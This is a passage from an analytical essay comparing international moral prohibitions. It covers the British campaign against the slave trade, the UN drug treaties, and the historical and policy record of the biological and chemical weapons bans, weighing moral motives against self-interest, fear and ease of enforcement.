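Kaufmann and Pape do find self-interest among the politicians who passed the laws. Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were committed abolitionists before 1807. The Tories, the conservative party that usually governed, wanted to look responsive to the public without giving more people the vote, and abolition was the easiest reform to concede. Their rivals, the Whigs, found that abolition met less resistance than any other reform. Kaufmann and Pape call such a bargain a "saintly logroll", in which a party backs a moral minority's programme and gains mainly respectability in return.

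After the electoral reform of 1832, the religious groups behind abolition made up about 21% of voters, more than the usual gap between the two main parties. In 1841, the government proposed to end the tariff preference for sugar from British colonies, which would have let in more slave-grown sugar. The government fell after 33 of its own members deserted it. Ministers could therefore be safest supporting a policy that was expensive for the country. A state can act on a moral conviction that most of its leaders don't share, provided that a determined minority can decide elections.

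### Why the abolitionists were willing to pay

Most Britons had thought slavery immoral since at least the mid-eighteenth century, but hardly anyone organised against it until the early 1780s. Moral unease alone did not produce a ban on the slave trade or on narcotics.

Most of the early organisers and donors were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. The law barred them from the universities and many public offices, and they blamed the Church and the aristocracy for their own treatment and for the corruption of the country. Colonial planters belonged to the same establishment. The planters persecuted Dissenting missionaries, and the Church owned two slave plantations in Barbados, so attacking slavery was a way of attacking the people who oppressed Dissenters at home.

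Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the abolitionists wanted above all to reform their own society. The abolitionists recognised Africans as children of God, but most knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them. Contacts with foreign campaigners did little to help the British movement, and its association with French radicals set it back by more than ten years. This challenges Nadelmann's view that such moral campaigns draw their power from a belief in a common humanity. If Kaufmann and Pape are right, sympathy for distant strangers is almost never enough to make a state accept large sacrifices. But they developed this theory from a single case, chosen because it was the most extreme, and they acknowledge that they can't use the same case to show how widely the theory applies.

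Fear also played a part. Many abolitionists believed that God punishes nations for their sins, and some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as such a punishment. James Stephen, a leading abolitionist, wrote in 1807 that if God was judging England, the reason lay in Africa and the West Indies. People who believed this thought a state endangered itself by continuing to trade slaves. This apparently self-protective motive depended entirely on the moral one, since God would have no reason to punish an innocent trade.

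Self-interested fears had a less consistent effect. In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony that became Haiti began a revolt that eventually ended slavery there. The revolt gave other slave colonies a selfish reason to stop importing captives who might rebel. Yet Kaufmann and Pape give it no role in the 1807 vote, and they argue that fear of revolution mostly delayed abolition. French revolutionaries opposed slavery, so British conservatives came to see abolition as a revolutionary cause, and the Commons rejected six abolition bills between 1795 and 1805.

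Fear helped the campaign more in later years. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, the abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton told the Commons that keeping slavery would lead to civil war in the colonies. In the 1840s, French abolitionists argued that France should free its slaves before Britain could incite them to revolt in some future war. These campaigners used self-protective arguments to win over people whom the moral argument had not persuaded.

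### How the rule reached other states

British abolitionists expected other countries to follow their example, and many formally did. The United States banned slave imports in 1808, and France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to end the trade between 1815 and 1826. Britain paid for some of these promises, including £400,000 to Spain in 1817. But at first none of these governments would accept terms that could have made the promises effective.

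The most important of these terms was a mutual right of search, which would have allowed British warships to stop slave ships flying foreign flags. Without it, a slave trader could escape by changing flags, often to the American one, much as Nadelmann's forger can move his press to the next country. Britain also wanted joint courts to try the crews, and the power to condemn a ship that was obviously fitted out for slaves even if it carried none.

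From 1811 to 1850, slave traders shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic, an average of about 525,000 per decade. Kaufmann and Pape write that the trade continued "almost unabated", but their own figures suggest some decline, since traders had brought 771,000 people to the Americas in the 1790s. British ships had carried 52% of the earlier trade, so traders under other flags, some of them British subjects, seem to have replaced part of the trade Britain gave up.

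Britain also undermined its own campaign. British consumers had paid for abolition for decades, but they were no longer willing to accept expensive sugar. In 1846, Parliament ended the tariff preference it had defended five years earlier, and Brazilian and Cuban planters expanded to meet British demand for cheap sugar. By the late 1840s, traders were shipping more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s.

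Britain relied increasingly on force. Its squadron off West Africa grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844. In 1839, Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil began to enforce its ban. Cuba, then a Spanish colony, banned further slave imports in 1867, also under British pressure.

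The United States and France were harder to coerce. In 1841, Britain claimed a right to check whether suspected slavers were entitled to fly the American flag, but backed down when the Americans objected. France had accepted mutual search in 1831, but its public resented the searches so much that Britain had to agree to suspend them in 1845. France left the trade after the revolution of 1848, when it freed its colonial slaves for reasons that had little to do with British pressure. The United States accepted mutual search only in 1862, during its civil war.

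Kaufmann and Pape estimate that direct British efforts ended about 80% of the slave trade, while independent French and American decisions ended the rest. Britain took up the campaign out of moral conviction, but Brazil and Cuba complied largely because of British power. A country that relies on coercion can't easily force states as strong as itself to comply.

Where governments enforced the ban also mattered. Thirty warships off Africa did not stop the trade, but it collapsed when local authorities closed the last two large markets. A slaver had to land hundreds of people on a coast, and a planter had to keep them on his land for years, so a government that wanted to find them usually could. Some governments did not want to, and in 1845 Cuba passed a law that forbade officials to search plantations for illegally imported slaves.

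### From Shanghai to the Single Convention

Britain applied its moral convictions selectively. In 1839, the year Parliament authorised the searches of Portuguese ships, Britain went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Opium from British India remained a large business for the rest of the century.

American missionaries in Asia were among the leading opponents of the opium trade. After the United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, Charles Brent, the Episcopal bishop there, campaigned against a plan to license opium sales. At his urging, President Theodore Roosevelt's government arranged an international commission in Shanghai in 1909. Brent chaired it, and Hamilton Wright, an American doctor and diplomat, pressed the thirteen participating governments for strict controls. The American government acted partly from conscience,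 but it also hoped that helping China against opium would win goodwill for American trade.

The Shanghai resolutions were not binding, but they led to the first international drug treaty, which delegates signed at The Hague in 1912. Many governments were slow to ratify it. The victors of the First World War solved this problem by writing the opium convention into the peace treaties, so that any state that ratified the Treaty of Versailles automatically ratified the drug treaty. Germany joined this way because it had lost the war, so its membership is little evidence of what Germans thought of opium.

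These early treaties were not a full ban. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter find in *Change is Possible* that the regime has focused almost entirely on supply since it began, but that its main principle until 1961 was regulation. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs combined the earlier agreements and moved the regime towards prohibition, though it still allows medical and scientific use.

### Evil and danger

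The preamble to the Single Convention gives two reasons for controlling drugs. It describes addiction as "a serious evil for the individual" and "fraught with social and economic danger to mankind" (quoted in Crick, 2012, *The development of the 'drugs as a threat' narrative*). The first phrase is about the user, and reflects the paternalism that Nadelmann included among moral motives. The second is about mankind as a whole, and sounds like fear of shared harm.

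The word "evil" is ambiguous, however. It can mean wickedness, but officials have also long used it for any serious misfortune, as in "the evils of poverty." The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaties for the UN, reads the preamble as mostly protective. According to INCB (2026), the parties saw coordinated and universal action as the most effective way to protect their citizens and provide for their medical needs.

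In *Drugs as an existential threat* (2012), Crick argues that securitisation theory can explain why the language of danger surrounding drugs has kept its power. The theory holds that an issue becomes a security matter when leaders persuade an audience that it threatens survival and so justifies exceptional measures. Governments have at different times described the production, supply and use of drugs as threats to individuals, nations or the whole world. Russia, for example, tried to have Afghan opium production recognised as a threat to international security.

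On this account, officials added arguments about danger to a campaign that missionaries had begun on moral grounds. Those arguments would have been useful, because a government that doubted opium was wicked might still worry about disorder and lost labour. But the preamble shows only which arguments the drafters thought worth including, not whether governments believed them or would have signed without them. *Security and the drug control dispositif*, a doctoral thesis on how the UN and the United States came to present drugs as an existential threat, observes that people often claim drugs have become a security issue but have rarely analysed the claim in depth.

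Governments' actions are better evidence of their fears than what they say. Kamminga (2019), in *States simply do not care*, looks at Afghanistan, which for years grew most of the world's opium while foreign armies occupied the country. He finds brief spikes of attention and some provincial campaigns to destroy poppies, but no sustained effort. American aircraft began bombing drug laboratories in November 2017, but he considers this a change in the war against insurgents. In his view, states were never convinced that Afghan drugs threatened their survival. He adds in a summary, *The failure of drug control in Afghanistan* (2019), that scholars who stress the language of existential threat overestimate how much the drug regime determines what states do.

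Kamminga's argument is persuasive, although one country's record can't prove it, especially since the armies in Afghanistan had other priorities and reasons not to anger farmers. States that believed opium was a danger to mankind would probably have done more about the fields where most of it grew. Adding the language of danger to a moral ban doesn't seem to have made states afraid enough to enforce it.

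### Ratification and drug use

The drug treaties have about as much formal support as a ban can get. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 186 parties to the Single Convention as amended, 184 to the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances and 192 to the 1988 convention against trafficking.

Yet an estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). That was 6.2% of the world's population aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2% a decade earlier. *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), from the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network that campaigns for drug policy reform, emphasises that the number of users rose by 34% over the decade. Part of that increase came from population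 growth. The share of people who use drugs rose by about 19%, which is the fairer measure of whether the ban is holding.

Cocaine production reached a record of more than 4,000 tonnes in 2024, according to Radio Generation's *Global drugs use hits 331 million* (2026).

States have widely complied with their drug-control obligations, but the activity they forbid has grown anyway. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Drug Report 2026* estimates that 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, about two-thirds of them for use or possession. Courts convicted around 2.2 million people. But 331 million people used drugs that year, so only about one user in 85 had such contact for use or possession.

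These figures are consistent with the ban having some effect. Far more people drink alcohol or smoke tobacco, which are legal in most countries, than use any illegal drug, and drug use might be much higher if cocaine were sold in supermarkets. The size of any effect is unknown because there is no comparable world without the treaties. But the figures show that the activity has not declined despite near-universal ratification and millions of arrests, and a decline was the test of a strong regime.

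### Why the bans turned out differently

Each ban had a moral motive and the support of one of the most powerful states of its time. A powerful sponsor alone therefore can't explain why the Atlantic slave trade ended while the drug trade grew.

Whether a moral norm spreads may depend on the kind of claim it makes. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reviews several ideas about which norms spread. One, which Sikkink had developed with Margaret Keck, is that norms spread well across cultures when they demand equality before the law, or when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the causal chain between the act and the injury is short. Slave traders injure people who have no choice, while drinkers mostly injure themselves. The idea would therefore explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes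 succeeded internationally, while the temperance campaign against alcohol failed, although many of the same people organised it.

By this standard, the campaign against drugs should have done about as badly as temperance, since most drug users, like drinkers, choose to take the drug. But nearly every state signed the drug treaties. One possible reason, which Finnemore and Sikkink mention, is that norms spread more easily when prominent and successful states hold them. The United States ended its national prohibition of alcohol in 1933 but kept its drug laws, and the global rules followed the same pattern, which fits Nadelmann's observation about dominant states.

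The language of danger may also have helped by presenting drug use as harmful to people other than the user. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against smoking and drinking grew stronger when people learned about second-hand smoke and harm to unborn children. A "danger to mankind" likewise threatens people who never take the drug. But the causal chain leading to these victims is much longer than on a slave ship, and people have to believe in every link to accept that the harm is real.

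A state may sign a treaty without much belief in it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that once roughly a third of states have adopted a norm, others often follow without any pressure at home, because their leaders want legitimacy, acceptance or esteem. If so, the last hundred ratifications of a treaty are weak evidence of moral conviction. The theory explains how a rule becomes law better than it explains whether the police will enforce it.

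Nadelmann's explanation, ease of enforcement, fits the difference in results better. By the 1850s, the slave trade depended mainly on Cuba, a colony that a single government could close to it. The drug trade has buyers in almost every country who help to hide it, and a courier can carry a valuable quantity of drugs in a suitcase.

Traffickers can also change the product. Governments identified 755 new psychoactive substances in 2024, including 118 that nobody had reported before. Sugar planters also replaced slaves with indentured labourers from India and China, whom they often treated brutally. But abolitionists considered indenture a lesser wrong than the slave trade, while a new synthetic opioid may be more dangerous than heroin.

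Afghanistan's recent opium ban suggests that a government's power and determination also matter. The Taliban banned opium cultivation in 2022, a year after retaking the country, and heroin production then fell sharply. Afghanistan had produced more than 6,000 tonnes of opium that year, and UN News reports that growers in Myanmar, Laos and Mexico have not made up the difference. Poppies were just as easy to see from the air when foreign armies were there, so visibility alone can't explain the change. The Taliban controlled the countryside and were willing to impose the loss on farmers. Whether or not their motive was religious, the result was limited to opium, since traffickers appear to be turning to fentanyls and other synthetic opioids, which don't require poppy fields.

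Moral conviction can also fade, even in the country that spread the ban. British governments kept up their campaign against the slave trade for sixty years, partly because they came to think national prestige depended on it. The United States still enforces many drug laws, but many American states now allow the sale of cannabis, as Canada does. Between 2015 and 2024, 57 countries and territories outside North America named the region as a source of cannabis they had seized, up from 11 in the previous decade.

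## Biological and chemical weapons: bans that mixed fear and revulsion

Governments agreed to ban poison gas and germ weapons in treaties of 1925, 1972 and 1993, even though a state that gives up these weapons, unlike one that gives up the slave trade, may later face an enemy that has kept them. In public, governments appealed to conscience, but declassified American records show that at least one government's private reasons were quite different.

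### A promise not to strike first

After the gas attacks of the First World War, delegates at a conference in Geneva agreed in 1925 to outlaw gas in war. France suggested the agreement and Poland proposed adding germ warfare, according to *Geneva Protocol* (1925), a treaty guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The treaty's preamble, which the guide reprints, uses the language of a moral ban, calling gas "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world".

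The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) explains that many governments entered reservations when they ratified the Protocol, declaring that it would bind them only towards other parties and would stop binding them towards any state whose forces or allies broke it. This kept their right to answer gas with gas. They could also prepare to do so, because the Protocol did not ban developing, making or storing these weapons and provided for no inspections. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the reservations, together with the Protocol's contractual character, made it a no-first-use agreement.

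These terms look more like a bargain between enemies, since someone with a moral motive would object to gas whoever used it. They don't rule out a moral motive, because many people who would never strike first think it right to strike back. But a moral motive is harder to reconcile with a promise that protected only the soldiers of other parties to the treaty, since gas does the same damage to a soldier's lungs whether or not his government has ratified it.

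In 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, said bluntly that his country still adhered to the ban but was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy that used them first. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that Kremlin leaders considered his statement a gross indiscretion. The Protocol allowed them to own such weapons, but they wanted the world to believe that only ruthless capitalist states did. Even Stalin's government, which had few scruples, evidently thought that owning them looked bad.

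AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol*, an online treaty record, lists 146 parties. According to The Trench, most of those that made reservations have since withdrawn them.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. No treaty required this, and no other country offered anything in return. Many of the government's papers on the decision are now public, so historians can read what officials told each other beforehand.

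The officials doubted that the weapons had much military use. In October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, described biological agents as highly toxic and cheap, but unreliable and hard to confine to a target. These agents would probably add little to an all-out nuclear war. The staff found that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Agents that only made people ill seemed useful mainly against a poor and unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

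The Council met on 18 November, and Mauroni reprints the minutes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pointed out that retaliating with germs would be slow, with perhaps two weeks for the first victims to fall ill and another two for the reply. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the programme as a deterrent and said that it was cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. Yet he also said that the United States would have to answer a germ attack with a massive conventional or nuclear strike, which left little use for its own biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, thought that biological weapons had no deterrent value. Wheeler conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about them than about chemical weapons.

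Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had a different argument. In 1963 he toured Fort Detrick, the army's centre for germ warfare, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. As Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he soon realised that the United States should not want a "super cheap strategic weapon" to exist at all. It already had hydrogen bombs, which few others could afford, and a weapon that almost any industrial country could make would help weaker states catch up. Meselson told Rezek, in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the official reasoning in 1969 was that the United States had more reliable weapons for all its major military needs, and that keeping a germ programme would have undermined its efforts to stop others from acquiring one.

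The second part is a clear case of fear of others' use, where the weapon harms its victims but may benefit its owner. It is uncertain how much this fear influenced the decision. The October summary doesn't include the argument, and the officials who met in November talked mainly about military value and public relations. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, certainly knew about the argument, because his friend Meselson had sent him papers on the subject. But the main evidence that it mattered comes from Meselson himself.

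The evidence for the influence of public protest is better. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) finds that the administration felt an urgent need to respond to growing criticism fuelled by the Vietnam War. Laird asked for a policy review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism. The night before the November meeting, he told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research. The October summary describes the political consequences of keeping a full capability as "unacceptable". Nixon told the November meeting that public relations were very important, and he made his announcement at Fort Detrick to get the best publicity.

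Nobody in the minutes argues that it would be wrong to kill people with disease. Moral conviction influenced the meeting from outside, because other people's disgust would hurt the government politically. This resembles the "saintly logroll" that Kaufmann and Pape found in the British Parliament, in which politicians gained respectability by supporting a moral minority's agenda. But unlike the large trade that Britain gave up, Nixon's programme was small, and most of his advisers thought it useless.

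Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons supports this reading. The United States then had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and most of the officials who met in November thought it needed them to deter the Soviet Union. Nixon kept them and promised only not to use them first. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". A government acting purely on conscience would have struggled to justify treating the two kinds of weapon differently, since nerve gas is hardly more humane than anthrax.

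Conscience, or at least the appearance of it, may have mattered more in the case of toxins, poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. Nixon had to decide whether his announcement covered them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option to use them, while Kissinger's paper favoured banning only those that came from living organisms. Meselson's memo quoted an editorial writer who asked how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. In February 1970, Nixon gave up all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that the memo's section on the president's credibility was the only part that had mattered. His remark is second-hand, but it fits the other evidence. An exception would have embarrassed Nixon after he had taken credit for a moral act.

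### The conscience of mankind

Nixon's decision allowed the United States to support a British proposal for a treaty. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids parties to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, all of which the Geneva Protocol had allowed. Each party's promise is separate and applies in all circumstances, so one party's violation doesn't release the others.

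The preamble to the Biological Weapons Convention declares that using germs as weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" and that states should spare no effort "to minimize this risk". The sentence combines moral revulsion with fear of what might happen. When Nixon sent the Convention to the Senate in August 1972, he began by saying he believed it would "enhance the security of the United States and the world community" (quoted in Byron, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2012).

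According to UNIDIR (2000), the UN's disarmament research institute, the Convention reflected Nixon's belief that biological weapons had very limited military value. If so, it is a good example of the selection effect. The United States had already decided in 1969 to do almost everything the treaty required, so its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained anyone. That compliance was also imperfect, as a Senate committee discovered in 1975 that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's order.

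The moral language may still have had an effect later. Meselson argues that any state that admitted having germ weapons would now risk drastic international action, because the Convention forbids them and people everywhere abhor them. Having them could therefore make a state less secure, which was less clear in 1969. Governments may have banned the weapons because they saw little use in them, and the ban and the revulsion then made the weapons even less useful.

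### How the Soviet Union broke the Convention

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the late 1920s, using natural diseases such as plague and anthrax. According to Zilinskas, its leaders decided on a much larger programme between 1969 and 1971, when the United States was abandoning its own. They wanted to genetically engineer bacteria and viruses better suited to war. The new programme began in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the Convention. The Soviet government was one of the treaty's depositaries, which keep its official documents.

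The Soviet Union's reasons are harder to establish than Nixon's because the documents are still secret. Most of the evidence comes from scientists in the civilian part of the programme, who were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. Zilinskas points to the Soviet view of foreign threats and to the way the armed forces acquired weapons. He also finds that biologists "played the military card". Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its leading scientists hoped that a weapons programme would bring genetic engineering to their laboratories. Some of the pressure to break the ban may therefore have come from scientists who were more interested in research than in war.

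*Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company. The programme may have employed as many as 65,000 people. One branch, code-named Ferment, worked on weapons against humans, and another, Ekology, on weapons against animals and crops.

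In 1979, a military laboratory near Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax and killed at least 64 people. American officials suspected a weapons programme, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave the Americans no right to inspect the site. They could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The full scale of the programme became known only through defectors. The two most important, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), were Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes and left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who left in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention and ordered an end to the offensive work. After Vladimir Putin came to power, senior Russian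 officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler cites a retired American general who suggested in 1964 that the United States could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by spreading brucellosis, a disabling disease, over the Soviet Union. Wampler thinks that such statements, and later the discovery of the CIA's stocks, helped convince Moscow that the American programme had never ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes an American disinformation campaign that may also have reinforced this belief.

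The Senate committee revealed the CIA's stocks in 1975, several years after the Soviet leaders had made their decision. The revelation could not have started the programme, though it could have helped to keep it going.

### What the violation counts against

If the worked example is a guide, it may not have mattered much whether Moscow believed the Americans had kept their germ weapons. Soviet leaders would have wanted such weapons if the Americans had kept theirs, and a secret arsenal would have been even more valuable if the Americans had not. They also did not have to fear retaliation in kind, because the United States had destroyed its stocks and had no inspectors to detect a violation.

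The violation is therefore strong evidence against an uninspected ban that rests on fear of others' use. It is weaker evidence about fear of shared harm, although germs can threaten their owners too. In 1937, a Soviet researcher caught plague during a vaccine experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. The authorities decided that his institute had endangered the city, but they moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away instead of shutting it down. The deaths at Sverdlovsk did not end the later programme either. Soviet leaders knew that their germs could kill their own citizens, but they treated this as a risk they could manage through distance and secrecy.

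These accidents killed dozens of people at most. An organism certain to reach everyone might have frightened the same leaders into stopping. But a government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it can contain a danger has the same incentives as one that fears only that others will use the weapon.

The Soviet case doesn't support moral bans either. The Convention condemned germ warfare in the name of mankind's conscience, and the Soviet government signed it while planning to violate it. But the case doesn't separately test the effect of motive, because the Convention also had no inspections. Nobody could have checked whether a government was complying, whether it had signed out of fear or on moral grounds.

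### A taboo on gas, or fear of retaliation

Gas offers more evidence about motive than germs do, because armies have often had the chance to use it. Richard Price, a political scientist, set out the moral explanation for their restraint in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He thought the cruelty of gas could not explain why people single it out, since shells and flamethrowers also kill horribly. He traced the taboo to a series of historical accidents. Poison had an old reputation as a treacherous weapon. At The Hague in 1899, most of the governments present agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. This was easy because no army yet depended on such shells. Armies broke the rule in the First World War, but it had already set gas apart as a weapon whose use needed special justification.

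On Price's account, the taboo then became self-reinforcing. Officers who doubted that their governments would permit gas prepared less for using it, which made it less attractive when war came. Each war without gas made the next use look more shocking. Price argued that deterrence alone could not explain why states avoided gas while using other terrible weapons, though he did not claim that morality explained everything.

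General Wheeler gave the opposing explanation in 1969, when he told Nixon that no state had ever started using gas against a country that also had it. He mentioned Italy's attacks in Africa and Egypt's in Yemen, where the victims could not retaliate in kind. If he was right, armies refrain from using gas only when they fear retaliation.

The cases below are a selection, but they include the best-known ones.

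| Possible attacker and victim | Could the victim reply in kind? | Did the attacker use lethal gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Barely | Yes |
| Germany and the Western Allies, in battle | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1944–45 | Weakly | No |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1960s | No | Yes |
| United States in Vietnam | No | No, but it used tear gas |
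| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Barely | Yes |
| Syrian government against rebels, from 2013 | No | Yes |

All five attackers that used lethal gas chose victims with little or no ability to retaliate, as Wheeler would have predicted. In Europe during the Second World War, both sides had large stocks of gas, but neither used it in battle. Deterrence is a more plausible explanation for Germany's restraint than moral scruple, since the same government murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers. Gas would also have slowed a German army that relied on movement. Meselson adds that troops with good masks and training can protect themselves fairly well, so gas often kills fewer soldiers than ordinary shells.

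Price's explanation fits the two American cases better. By the last year of the war, Japan could have done little to retaliate. Some American officers proposed using gas against its island garrisons, but the government never agreed. According to Mauroni, President Franklin Roosevelt was adamantly opposed to gas except as a deterrent, although his administration produced more of it than any before. Japan could still have gassed Chinese civilians in reply, so deterrence may have played some part even here.

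The records from 1969 also include a case where fear of retaliation did not apply. Officials were considering chemicals that would disable people without killing them. These would have been most useful in a first strike on a poorly equipped enemy, which could not have retaliated with chemicals of its own. Kissinger's staff still recommended promising not to use them first. One argument was that most nations would think such use violated the Geneva Protocol, and another was that it might lead to the use of lethal gas.

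Yet the same officials insisted on keeping tear gas, which the army was using in Vietnam to drive enemy soldiers out of cover, often before killing them with other weapons. Many governments thought this broke the Protocol. Nixon responded by proposing to ratify the Protocol while stating that the United States needed tear gas and would use it. A taboo is a prohibition that people keep without weighing costs and benefits, and these officials weighed them constantly. Their restraint depended partly on how strongly other people felt, and they abandoned it where the military advantage seemed worth the criticism.

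Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s were a test of both explanations. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Meselson judges that gas was quite effective against soldiers with little protection or training. In March 1988, Iraqi forces also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians. Iraq denied using gas for most of the war, which suggests that its leaders knew others would condemn it. But the Security Council imposed no sanctions, and several governments kept helping Iraq because they feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of gas.

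In Syria, the response was stronger. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria's government denied responsibility but joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2014, international inspectors confirmed the use of chlorine in three Syrian villages, according to Wikipedia's *Geneva Protocol*, but did not say which side was responsible. Later investigations blamed the government for several attacks, including one with sarin in 2017. The government had joined the treaty under threat, and it cheated when the gain seemed worth the risk. Moral outrage probably helped make the threat believable, since ordinary bombs had killed far more rebels without any similar response.

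### What inspectors added

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Each party must declare its chemical weapons stocks and the factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons or their ingredients. If one party suspects another, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though no party has ever done so.

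Chemical companies helped design these rules. Meselson recalls that the industry's reputation had suffered after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 book about pesticides, and that companies liked the idea of publicly opposing chemical weapons. Monsanto and DuPont released two employees to help the negotiators work out what inspectors could see and sample. The companies also wanted to keep the treaty from hurting their business. Their concern for their reputation, which depended on the public's moral feelings, made enforcement easier.

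By July 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that parties had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Russia had declared the largest, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. This is a useful comparison with the Soviet germ programme because the two treaties addressed similar fears and Russia inherited both arsenals, but only the chemical treaty had inspectors. The comparison isn't perfect, because Russia in the 1990s was a very different country from the Soviet Union and received foreign money to destroy the weapons.

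Inspectors have a harder time finding weapons that a government hasn't declared. In 2018, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed, to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. A few grams are enough for a murder, and inspectors on a routine visit couldn't be sure of finding them. But an army that wanted to fight with gas would need many tonnes, as well as shells and trained troops, which are much harder to hide.

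Germ weapons are closer to the spy's end of this range. Wheeler measured the American stocks in "pounds, not tons", and said that Pine Bluff, the production plant, could start production in 30 days. A government with that ability could comply on the day of an inspection and have weapons again a month or so later. Nadelmann's point about ease of enforcement therefore applies even when comparing two bans with similar motives.

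Diplomats tried to give the Biological Weapons Convention an inspection system anyway. In July 2001, the United States rejected their draft protocol. It doubted that inspections could verify compliance, and it worried about exposing its defensive research and companies' secrets. Meselson thinks the worry about companies was largely mistaken. The American drug makers' association opposed visits to factories, but he asked the head of the drug company Merck, who said he would welcome verification and that the association had never consulted him. But one executive can't speak for an industry, and his consent would not have solved the problem of small stocks that a government can replace quickly.

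### Compliance in 2025 and 2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, and the main accusations of violating it now concern Ukraine. The United States has accused Russian forces there of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such attacks had become common. Russia denies this. OPCW laboratories have found the tear gas CS in samples from the front but have not determined who used it. The Convention forbids the use of tear gas as a method of warfare, ending an exception that Nixon's officials had wanted to keep.

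Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, and its successors promised to cooperate with the OPCW. Inspectors have begun to visit places they could not reach before. The OPCW said in 2025 that there might be more than 100 sites linked to the old programme, far more than Assad's government had declared. This suggests that his government deceived inspectors for years, despite their powers.

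The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022, its parties set up a working group to discuss compliance and verification, among other subjects. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it had not agreed on a verification system by then. It can continue until the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention using an AI verification system. That April, the US State Department had reported that Russia and North Korea both maintained offensive biological weapons programmes, a charge that Russia rejects. Outsiders cannot settle the question while Russia's military institutes remain closed.

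### How fear and revulsion worked together

With gas, revulsion came first. Governments condemned it in 1899, before they had much experience of it, and again in 1925, after they had seen what it did. The 1925 ban also covered germ weapons, though armies had hardly used them. By 1969, American officials opposed germ weapons mainly because they doubted the weapons were useful, and perhaps also because they feared weaker states would acquire them.

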